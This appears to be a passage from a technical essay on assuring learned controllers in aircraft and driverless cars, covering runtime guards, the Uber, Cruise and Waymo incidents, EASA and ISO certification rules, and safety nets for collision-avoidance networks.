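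The record of Auto GCAS shows that a guard can save lives without a model of why the controller failed. But that record covers only failures by human pilots, such as fainting and disorientation. A neural network might fail more often, or in situations the system's designers never considered.

### Learned agents behind old limits

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out different flight controls. The US defence research agency DARPA (2023) reports that the first learned agents to fly it came from four organisations. The agents controlled the aircraft within limits enforced by a system of "safety trips". According to the aviation publication The Air Current, this system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers left its core unchanged when they installed the computers for machine learning. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect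 the agents.

The agents later flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agents during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

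Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* also reports no pilot take-overs in the 21 flights before the dogfights. That record is compatible with a true take-over rate of up to 13% per flight. The flight-critical software changed by more than 100,000 lines in less than a year, so the flights did not test one fixed system. The record also does not show how often the agents reached a limit, because the pilot does not need to take over when a safety trip works.

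The flights are better evidence that guards have a practical benefit. The team could try agents from several developers, and change them quickly, without changing the core of the old safety system. The structural limits that the team added before the live flights also mattered, because the agents had learned in simulations with no rule against overloading the airframe. An agent that beats human pilots in such a simulator may do so with manoeuvres that would damage a real aircraft.

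### How driverless cars combine learning with checks

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has moved from many small specialist modules to fewer, larger models. The company says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights become unmaintainable at scale. It also rejects using a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. A separate validation layer checks every path that the learned driver proposes and can reject it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, justified such caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

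Unlike a Simplex guard, this validation layer is partly learned. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws using techniques that include reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that combines the sensor data and a decoder that uses the result to produce both the car's path and signals for validating that path. If the first model misses a cyclist, both the path and the signals could be wrong.

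Waymo also builds its simulator and its "critic", a program that looks for bad driving, on the same foundation model. Sharing the model makes development efficient, but a blind spot in it could affect the driver, the tests and the evaluation of the tests at the same time. How serious this is depends on how much the driver, simulator and critic differ after their separate training, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

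According to The Next Web (2026), Zoox, another robotaxi company, separates its check earlier by giving its collision checker its own perception, and the checker can veto a path that the main system has planned. Zoox says in a job notice, *Software Engineer* (2026), that this perception combines geometric algorithms with deep learning. The checker is therefore a partly learned redundant channel, which raises the usual question of whether it would fail at the same time as the main system. NVIDIA also sells driving software that runs two systems in parallel, a single large learned system and a safety-certified system for perception and planning.

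A separate checker protects only against the hazards it is designed to detect. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on up to 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke at emergency scenes, according to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A checker designed to find solid obstacles might not veto a path into smoke.

### Waymo's crash record

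By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

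The comparison counts all crashes in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles, and Waymo weights them by where its own cars drive. The weighting matters because the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, go unreported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

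The figure for serious crashes rests on very few events, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The crash comparison excludes freeways and includes little or no driving in snow, and the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

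Within these limits the result is strong. It comes from the company that makes the cars, but the crash reports are public and the method has passed peer review. However, the result covers the whole service, including the remote staff who give the cars guidance, and pools all the software versions Waymo has used. If a new version had a fault that caused a serious crash once every 100 million miles on average, there would still be an 82% chance of no such crash in its first 20 million miles, and the good record of earlier versions would hide the risk.

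### Tempe, 2018: a change of label erased the past

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 107 metres away. Even within the system's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' report, includes a record of how the software interpreted her:

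| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
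| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The classifications were wrong, but the path-prediction program made the errors much worse by discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The system had been detecting the woman for seconds as she moved steadily across the road, but it repeatedly treated her as a new object. The designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Whether or not the classifier was learned, these were design decisions about how to use its output. A contract for the path predictor should have required it to work even when the classification changed.

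The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Another rule limited the increase in deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second. Under that rule, braking immediately would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 miles per hour before impact. Removing the delay alone would therefore not have prevented the collision, although a slower impact might have been less severe.

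The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function, so the real benefit may have been smaller.

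After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes. These changes let Uber's system and Volvo's run together. The obstacles to redundancy had been solvable engineering problems at the interface between the two systems.

With Volvo's system off, the human operator was the main protection in an emergency. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cars had already driven this test route about 50,000 times, which probably made it easier to believe that the car needed little supervision.

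### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that caused harm

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

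A learned component contributed to the first impact. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the component correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane. The car predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

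According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman points out that Exponent also found the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent a braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

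The next error occurred in the subsystem that chooses what the car does after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that this subsystem can keep the car where it is or make it pull over, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It mistook the frontal impact for a side impact and chose to pull over, although the car could have remained stationary, which would have been the right response. The report does not specify whether any of the subsystem was learned, but in either case the mistake was in selecting a fallback.

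The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging her. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise what they were.

When the woman's body resisted the car's motion and a wheel began to slip, a much simpler check triggered a mode that slowed the car to a stop. The car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check compared the wheel's actual movement with its expected movement, which required no understanding of the scene. Designers can use such a check to detect a problem even when perception has missed the cause, although in this case it came after the harm had begun.

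Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which suggests the components behaved as designed. A proof that the car could pull over safely would have been relevant only if it covered people under the car as well as visible obstacles. The monitor would have needed to detect people under the car, or keep the car still when it could not rule them out. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision.

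Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed only the collision subsystem, a repair that the modular design made easier. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) states that Cruise had gone out of business by the time the regulator closed its investigation, so fleet records could not show whether the repair worked.

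A similar hazard later appeared at Zoox. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox car that was stopped or moving very slowly could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. Zoox had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but it would not help if there had been no collision.

### San Francisco, 2025: many cars needing help at once

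Stopping and waiting for a person to help is often the safest response for one car. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. It also disrupted mobile networks while Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

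Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays mainly to a safety procedure. The learned driver treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

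An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once in 100 minutes and each request takes half a minute to handle. On average, five people are then busy, a quarter of a staff of 20. If a power cut makes every moving car need help once in ten minutes, keeping up would take about 50 people. The 20 on duty can answer only 40 requests a minute, enough to keep 400 cars moving while the other 600 wait for help or receive it.

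This is a coincident failure across machines rather than across channels in one machine. Testing a car alone at a dark traffic light would not reveal it, because remote staff would answer that car promptly. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking one another, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if the control system treats each car independently.

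Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. It then began giving them more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check from some decisions. Waymo's crash statistics count only crashes in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, so they would reflect any increase in collisions at dark junctions but not a delayed ambulance.

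### Why fleet records seldom isolate the effect of modules

These cases revealed assumptions that might have gone unnoticed in a proof or a test, for example that an object keeps its classification, that nobody is under the car, and that remote staff are available. Engineers can now write these assumptions down and test them. But the cases do not show how often modular controllers fail compared with undivided ones, because accident reports describe the hand-overs and checks that went wrong, and there is little public record of those that worked.

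Waymo's comparison does not answer this question either, because it compares a whole driverless service with human drivers. Waymo's cars also have lidar and detailed maps, and some human drivers are drunk. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its path prediction, emergency braking and staffing, turned Volvo's braking system back on, and lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. A better safety record afterwards would not show which of these changes had helped.

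A company could compare two designs by assigning them randomly to cars in the same city. If one design had Waymo's present rate of injury crashes and the other had half that rate, about 70 million miles with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same comparison for serious crashes would need more than 4 billion miles with each. Large fleets can therefore measure big effects on ordinary injuries, but not on the rare disasters that matter most in a safety case. Zoox makes a related point in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), saying that a measure based on likelihood and severity is not enough for rare collision-avoidance scenarios.

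Logs of vetoes and hand-overs would provide far more data than crashes. A company could record every path that its checker rejected and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. The company could count the checker's interventions from the logs, but its estimate of how many crashes they prevented would depend on how realistically the simulated road users reacted. The logs would also omit dangers that neither the driver nor the checker had noticed, so the company would still need to examine crashes, near misses and complaints from people outside the car.

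## What certification rules and safety cases accept as evidence

An aviation authority has to decide whether to approve an aircraft before it has a service record. The authority can ask for the failure rates of motors and valves, but not of software. According to the concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and do not assign a reliability figure to software. Developers instead have to follow a process strict enough to make dangerous mistakes unlikely. Road-vehicle standards take much the same approach. The maker of a modular controller needs to know how strict that process must be for each specialist, and how much of it to repeat after changing one.

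### How the rules set the level of rigour

Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level is A if a failure could destroy the aircraft, B if the effect could be hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if a failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence developers have to produce. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

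Some of these objectives, such as the test coverage required at the higher levels, mean little for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The road standard ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4), and how hard the harm would be to avoid (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives integrity level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. If a fault could kill someone and nobody could prevent the death, the level is D when the situation makes up more than a tenth of driving (a total of 10), but B when it makes up less than 1% (a total of 8). This is a reasonable way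 to limit overall risk, but it requires less rigour in rare situations, where road tests also supply the least evidence.

### Splitting a requirement between two components

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two components. In every permitted split, the levels of the two parts add up to the original level, counting quality management as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. A level D requirement can be split into D and quality management, C and A, or B and B.

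A safety requirement may be split between two components only if each can satisfy the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for causes that could make both fail, and for ways in which a failure of one could make the other fail. They may use the split only if they find no plausible cause of either kind or control each one they find. The numerical target for random hardware faults still applies unchanged to the whole.

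The aviation guidelines, ARP4754B, have a similar rule. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent components both fail, one may have level A and the other a level as low as C, or both may have level B. Adding a third component does not lower the levels of the first two. Independence here covers both the components' requirements, so that one misunderstanding does not lead to the same mistake in both, and the way developers build them.

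The bridge-inspection drone's specialists do not qualify for such a split because none of them can do another's job, but a guard can, since it could prevent a collision whatever the specialists command. The guard, including its sensors, then has to meet the higher level in full.

A second learned channel is harder to justify. EASA asks makers who duplicate a function to confirm that they get the improvement they expect, for example by checking that the two items have uncorrelated errors. Such checks are too coarse for the most demanding claims, so makers would also need an argument based on the causes of failure. If two networks are trained on the same recordings, an engineer can identify those recordings as a common cause of failure without running an experiment.

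### What EASA accepts from learned components

EASA's concept paper is not law, but EASA already applies its first two issues to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. The unit of approval is the "constituent", a group of one or more trained models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs. Issue 2, from March 2024, sets three limits that matter for modular controllers:

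- A learned constituent may not contain any item at level A or B.
- Makers may not lower the level of an item inside a learned constituent.
- Different constituents of one system may have different levels.

The drone's makers can give the cruise specialist a lower level than the more dangerous landing specialist if each specialist is a separate constituent, but not if the specialists and selector form one constituent. With separate constituents, the selector would presumably need the highest level of any specialist, because a faulty selector could put the wrong one in charge near the ground.

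Together with the splitting rule, these limits seem to leave one route for a learned controller whose failure could be catastrophic, which is to assign level A to a conventional guard and level C to the learned constituent. Two learned channels at level B each would satisfy the splitting rule but not EASA's limits.

Issue 2 also describes using guards when makers cannot meet all the objectives for training and explaining a network, which EASA expects will sometimes happen. Makers may then reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. However, a guard cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose company builds a system with an independent check on every important action, write that civil-aviation frameworks place learned components behind an independently designed monitor. This overstates EASA's position,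 since EASA asks makers to decide whether they need an extra layer and lists a monitor with a backup as one option.

EASA's concept paper departs from aviation's practice of not assigning failure rates to software. Where a safety assessment needs figures, EASA wants makers to use a network's measured errors to estimate cautiously how often it will fail, with a margin in case it does worse on new data. EASA warns that these errors are averages, and concedes in a footnote that linking them to safety analysis needs more research. A specialist can have a low average error and still fail every time it starts from one particular entry state.

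Issue 2 also gives little guidance for a drone that flies by itself. It covers systems that assist a person, or that work with a person who can intervene in every action. A system whose operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends a flight only after an alert belongs to a higher category, which Issue 2 defers. EASA (2026) added that category and reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until August 12, 2026. Many specialist modules are trained with reinforcement learning, so its addition matters as much as the new category.

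*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal, describes two changes relevant to guards. Under the first, an independent oversight system could stand in for a watchful human when nobody supervises the flight. Under the second, a maker could earn a one-level reduction by showing that a system makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. Assessments have traditionally covered only what happens when a system fails, which leaves out benefits such as those of the F-16's ground-collision guard, which has saved about a dozen pilots.

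Binding rules are being developed separately. EASA made its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the first to individual fields of aviation.

### The joint standard and the American approach

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) by SAE. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The responsible committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives December 31, 2026,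 and also lists an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The draft uses the same idea of a constituent as EASA. It also states that examining items separately cannot confirm that an installed network still behaves like the trained one, so developers have to check this in the combined system. Approving each specialist's software in a modular controller would therefore not be enough to approve the controller.

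The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and starts with learned systems in low-risk uses. One early project was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It has level D because the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that being only part of a larger program did not relax the network's requirements. Collins and the FAA agreed on acceptable evidence for this function, so the agreement does not automatically cover a different network.

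The FAA also worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a network and pays too little attention to evaluating the finished one. It wants evidence about six characteristics of a trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A maker could measure all six for each of the drone's specialists, but none of them concerns the hand-over from one network to another, so hand-overs would need their own requirements.

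### Standards for guards and for road vehicles

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance in aircraft, comes closest to making a guard the basis for approval. It describes how to put a guard, with one or more fallbacks, around a complex function. The guard must be developed with rigour appropriate to the hazard, but the complex function can be developed with less. A selector and all its specialists could count as the complex function. Retraining any of these modules would then not invalidate the main safety argument, provided that the guard's assumptions still held. The authority still decides whether to accept this method for a particular aircraft.

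For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses a cyclist in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety argument that covers the data, the architecture, the tests and monitoring after release. Makers can include redundant models and conventional monitors in that argument, but the standard assigns them no fixed credit. When a model changes, makers must re-examine the parts of the argument that depend on it.

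UL 4600 applies to fully autonomous products, and its central requirement is a safety case. It does not prescribe a type of controller or a number of test miles. A maker who relies on redundancy has to address causes that could make redundant parts fail together. If a component changes, the maker has to analyse the effect on the safety case and update it. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would reveal false assumptions. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so following any of these road standards is voluntary.

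### Safety nets: a certification argument in full

Most learned policies have no complete specification to compare them with. Collision avoidance networks are an exception because they imitate a table of advisories, which serves as the specification. A "safety net" combines the networks with a second, smaller table of their mistakes.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies the idea to two simplified open-source systems. The horizontal one chooses among five turn advisories. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. The vertical one chooses among nine climb and descent advisories and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The method works as follows:

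1. Divide the inputs into a grid. Each horizontal network has 53,792 grid points and each vertical network has 4,053,465.
2. Train each network on every point of its grid, without holding any back.
3. Run the trained network on every point again, and store each point where it disagrees with the original table, together with the correct advisory.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is among the stored exceptions, issue the stored advisory. Otherwise, issue the network's.

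The combined system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. A less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions, but the advisories stay correct.

| System | Inputs handled by the networks | Networks | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, 40 networks | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical, 9 networks | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

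The paper compares these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-only version would need. Current flight computers have about 512 MB. Each decision takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system has to make one a second.

The paper matches this procedure to eleven certification objectives in EASA's Issue 2. One objective requires a limit on how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on those it has learned. For large networks, statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful. Here the difference is exactly zero, because the network has learned every valid grid point. Under two other objectives, developers must verify that the trained network, and later the installed one, meets its requirements. The run over every point does this for all possible cases, whereas ordinary tests would cover only a sample. The paper argues that the same run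 fulfils or partly addresses the remaining eight objectives, which concern measured performance, stability, robustness and the completeness of the checks.

Proposed Issue 03 would split the first objective into a prediction before testing and a check after it. The safety net satisfies the check, but the prediction still depends on the loose statistical limits.

The argument also needs an exception to another EASA objective, that training, validation and test data be separate. The safety net uses the whole table for all three. This is reasonable because separate test data are meant to show how a network handles unfamiliar inputs, and here there are none. The applicant would still have to persuade the authority to accept the exception.

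### What agreement with the table leaves open

The guarantee holds only at grid points, but aircraft also fly between them. In the horizontal system, the grid lines for the intruder's direction are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet, that is about 1,570 feet to the side, about three times the 500 feet that Bak and Tran counted as a collision. The original system interpolated between the table's scores, so a safety net can give a different advisory between grid points even though the two systems agree at every grid point.

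An earlier version of the method avoided this problem by proving agreement throughout each box of states. Verification programs such as Reluplex checked 304,000 boxes, but only for one time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft. The later version covers more times and adds the vertical system, but its guarantee is weaker.

A perfect copy of the table is also only as safe as the table. If the table was built from a model in which pilots react faster than they really do, the safety net will reproduce the resulting mistakes exactly. Bak and Tran found collisions in the ACAS Xu networks by following whole encounters, and none of the eleven objectives replaces that kind of search. The two methods would combine well, because the search requires a controller that rounds its inputs to a grid, which a safety net already does.

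The memory savings are smaller than the 4 GiB figure suggests, because that figure belongs to a much larger system. The horizontal demonstration has about 2.15 million grid points. A plain array with one byte for the advisory at each point would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net, and would give the same answers without any networks. For the vertical system, the array would take about 35 MiB, or 17 MiB with two advisories packed into each byte. The paper estimates that better storage would shrink its vertical safety net to about 20 MiB.

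Networks could save memory at full scale, where the paper estimates 1.2 billion grid points for each horizontal subsystem. But if the networks for 40 such subsystems still disagreed with the table on 0.35% of points, there would be 168 million exceptions to store. The paper's compact format for the horizontal system uses 13 bytes per exception, so these would fill about 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of current flight computers. The paper warns against treating its sizes as estimates for the certified system.

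The assurance level is another obstacle. The paper says a wrong advisory could have catastrophic effects. If the safety assessment put the function at level A or B, EASA would not yet accept a learned constituent, however many objectives it met. An applicant could make a good argument that the exhaustive check makes this restriction unnecessary here.

Few other policies could use a safety net, because it needs a correct answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all. The bridge drone's inspection specialist works from camera images, and nobody has a table of the right action for every image.

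### Replacing one specialist

Aircraft makers rarely have to repeat a whole certification after a change. Under existing rules in Europe and the United States, they show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, still comply. The value of a modular controller therefore depends on whether its makers can show which parts a new specialist does not affect.

With a safety net, engineers can show this completely. If they retrain one of the 40 horizontal networks, they run it on its 53,792 grid points, which takes about a second at the measured speed, and rebuild its list of exceptions. The system then issues the same advisory as before at every grid point, so no sequence of advisories can change and no hand-over needs another test. Engineers still have to check memory, timing and the installed files.

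They would not have to trust the training program either. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. By the same reasoning, the training program would not need qualification, because the network it produces is checked against the table. The program that does the checking would need qualification, because nothing else verifies its work.

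A new landing specialist changes the drone's behavior, so the drone's makers would have to test landings and the hand-overs into them again. They would also have to examine cases where the specialist breaks off a landing and returns control to the cruise specialist. The selector's decisions may change too if it uses the specialists' confidence to choose among them. A guard limits the harm from all of these changes, as long as its position estimates stay accurate.

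Aviation has a precedent for approving software in pieces. Modern airliners run many programs on shared computers, and the DO-297 guidelines for these computers let authorities accept the programs one by one. This works because the operating system gives each program its own memory and share of processing time, so that one cannot disturb another. The same technique could stop a faulty landing specialist from overwriting the cruise specialist's weights. But both specialists fly the same drone, and the operating system cannot prevent one from leaving it tilted and sinking, a state from which the other then has to recover.

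The rules on changes to learned components are still incomplete. EASA says that makers may need new criteria for classifying changes to an approved design that uses AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA expects an impact analysis even when the network stays the same and only the computer or its software changes. No current guidance specifies in advance which evidence remains valid when a maker replaces one specialist. The drone's makers would benefit from agreeing on this with the authority before the first approval, while they can still place the boundaries between constituents where changes are likely.

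### Joining unlike evidence in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the reasoning written between the levels. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a full argument of this kind for the earlier version of the method.

Suppose the drone's makers want to claim, before the learned controller's first flight, that it will hit a structure at most ten times in 100,000 flight hours. They have a proof that the guard prevents such collisions if four conditions hold. A collision then requires at least one condition to fail, so its rate is at most the sum of the rates at which they fail. (All the figures are invented.)

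| Condition in the proof | Evidence | Failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The measured distance is right to within 0.3 metres | 100,000 hours of recordings from piloted drones with the same sensors, and no larger error | 3 |
| The drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared | Bench tests and failure records for the motors | 2 |
| The guard acts on time | Timing analysis of the program and failure data for its computer | 1 |
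| The sensors can detect every structure at the site | Surveys before the first flight, and inspectors' estimates of what they miss | 3 |

The total of nine supports the claim. The addition does not require independence, and the proof can combine field recordings, laboratory tests and human judgement. None of the evidence directly concerns the specialist modules, so the makers could replace one without rebuilding the whole case.

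The total has no definite confidence level, because the first figure is a statistical limit with 95% confidence and the last is an opinion. The recordings also come from human pilots, and a learned controller may fly faster or closer to the structure. No row covers the possibility that the proof needs a fifth condition nobody has thought of. Engineers can review the proof, but they cannot count how often they overlook such conditions.

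### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is safe and may overlook evidence that it is not. Leveson recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

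The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had failed to identify the danger, and that the work on it had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

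Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and focused on risks, and proposed calling them "risk cases". Other defenders say that every certification method relies on an argument, and that a safety case at least puts it in writing. A maker who completes all 71 objectives of DO-178C has shown that the developers did certain things, but the standard leaves largely unstated why this makes the program safe. This defense shows that a checklist can also hide a bad argument, but not that people who write safety cases will look hard for the flaws.

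*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that people writing a safety case search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. For the drone's first row, a defeater might be that learned flight shakes the camera more than piloted flight. For the second, it might be that a cold battery weakens the brakes. The makers would then have to record learned flights under supervision and test the motors in winter.

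Defeaters help only if somebody thinks of them, and the people who wrote the safety case may be the least likely to do so. This is a good reason for UL 4600 to require independent assessment, although an assessor who only reads the documents will mostly see what the makers chose to include. Assessors who have their own simulator and can choose the test conditions can look for failures the makers did not consider. Bak and Tran's search, which works backwards from a collision, is a useful model.
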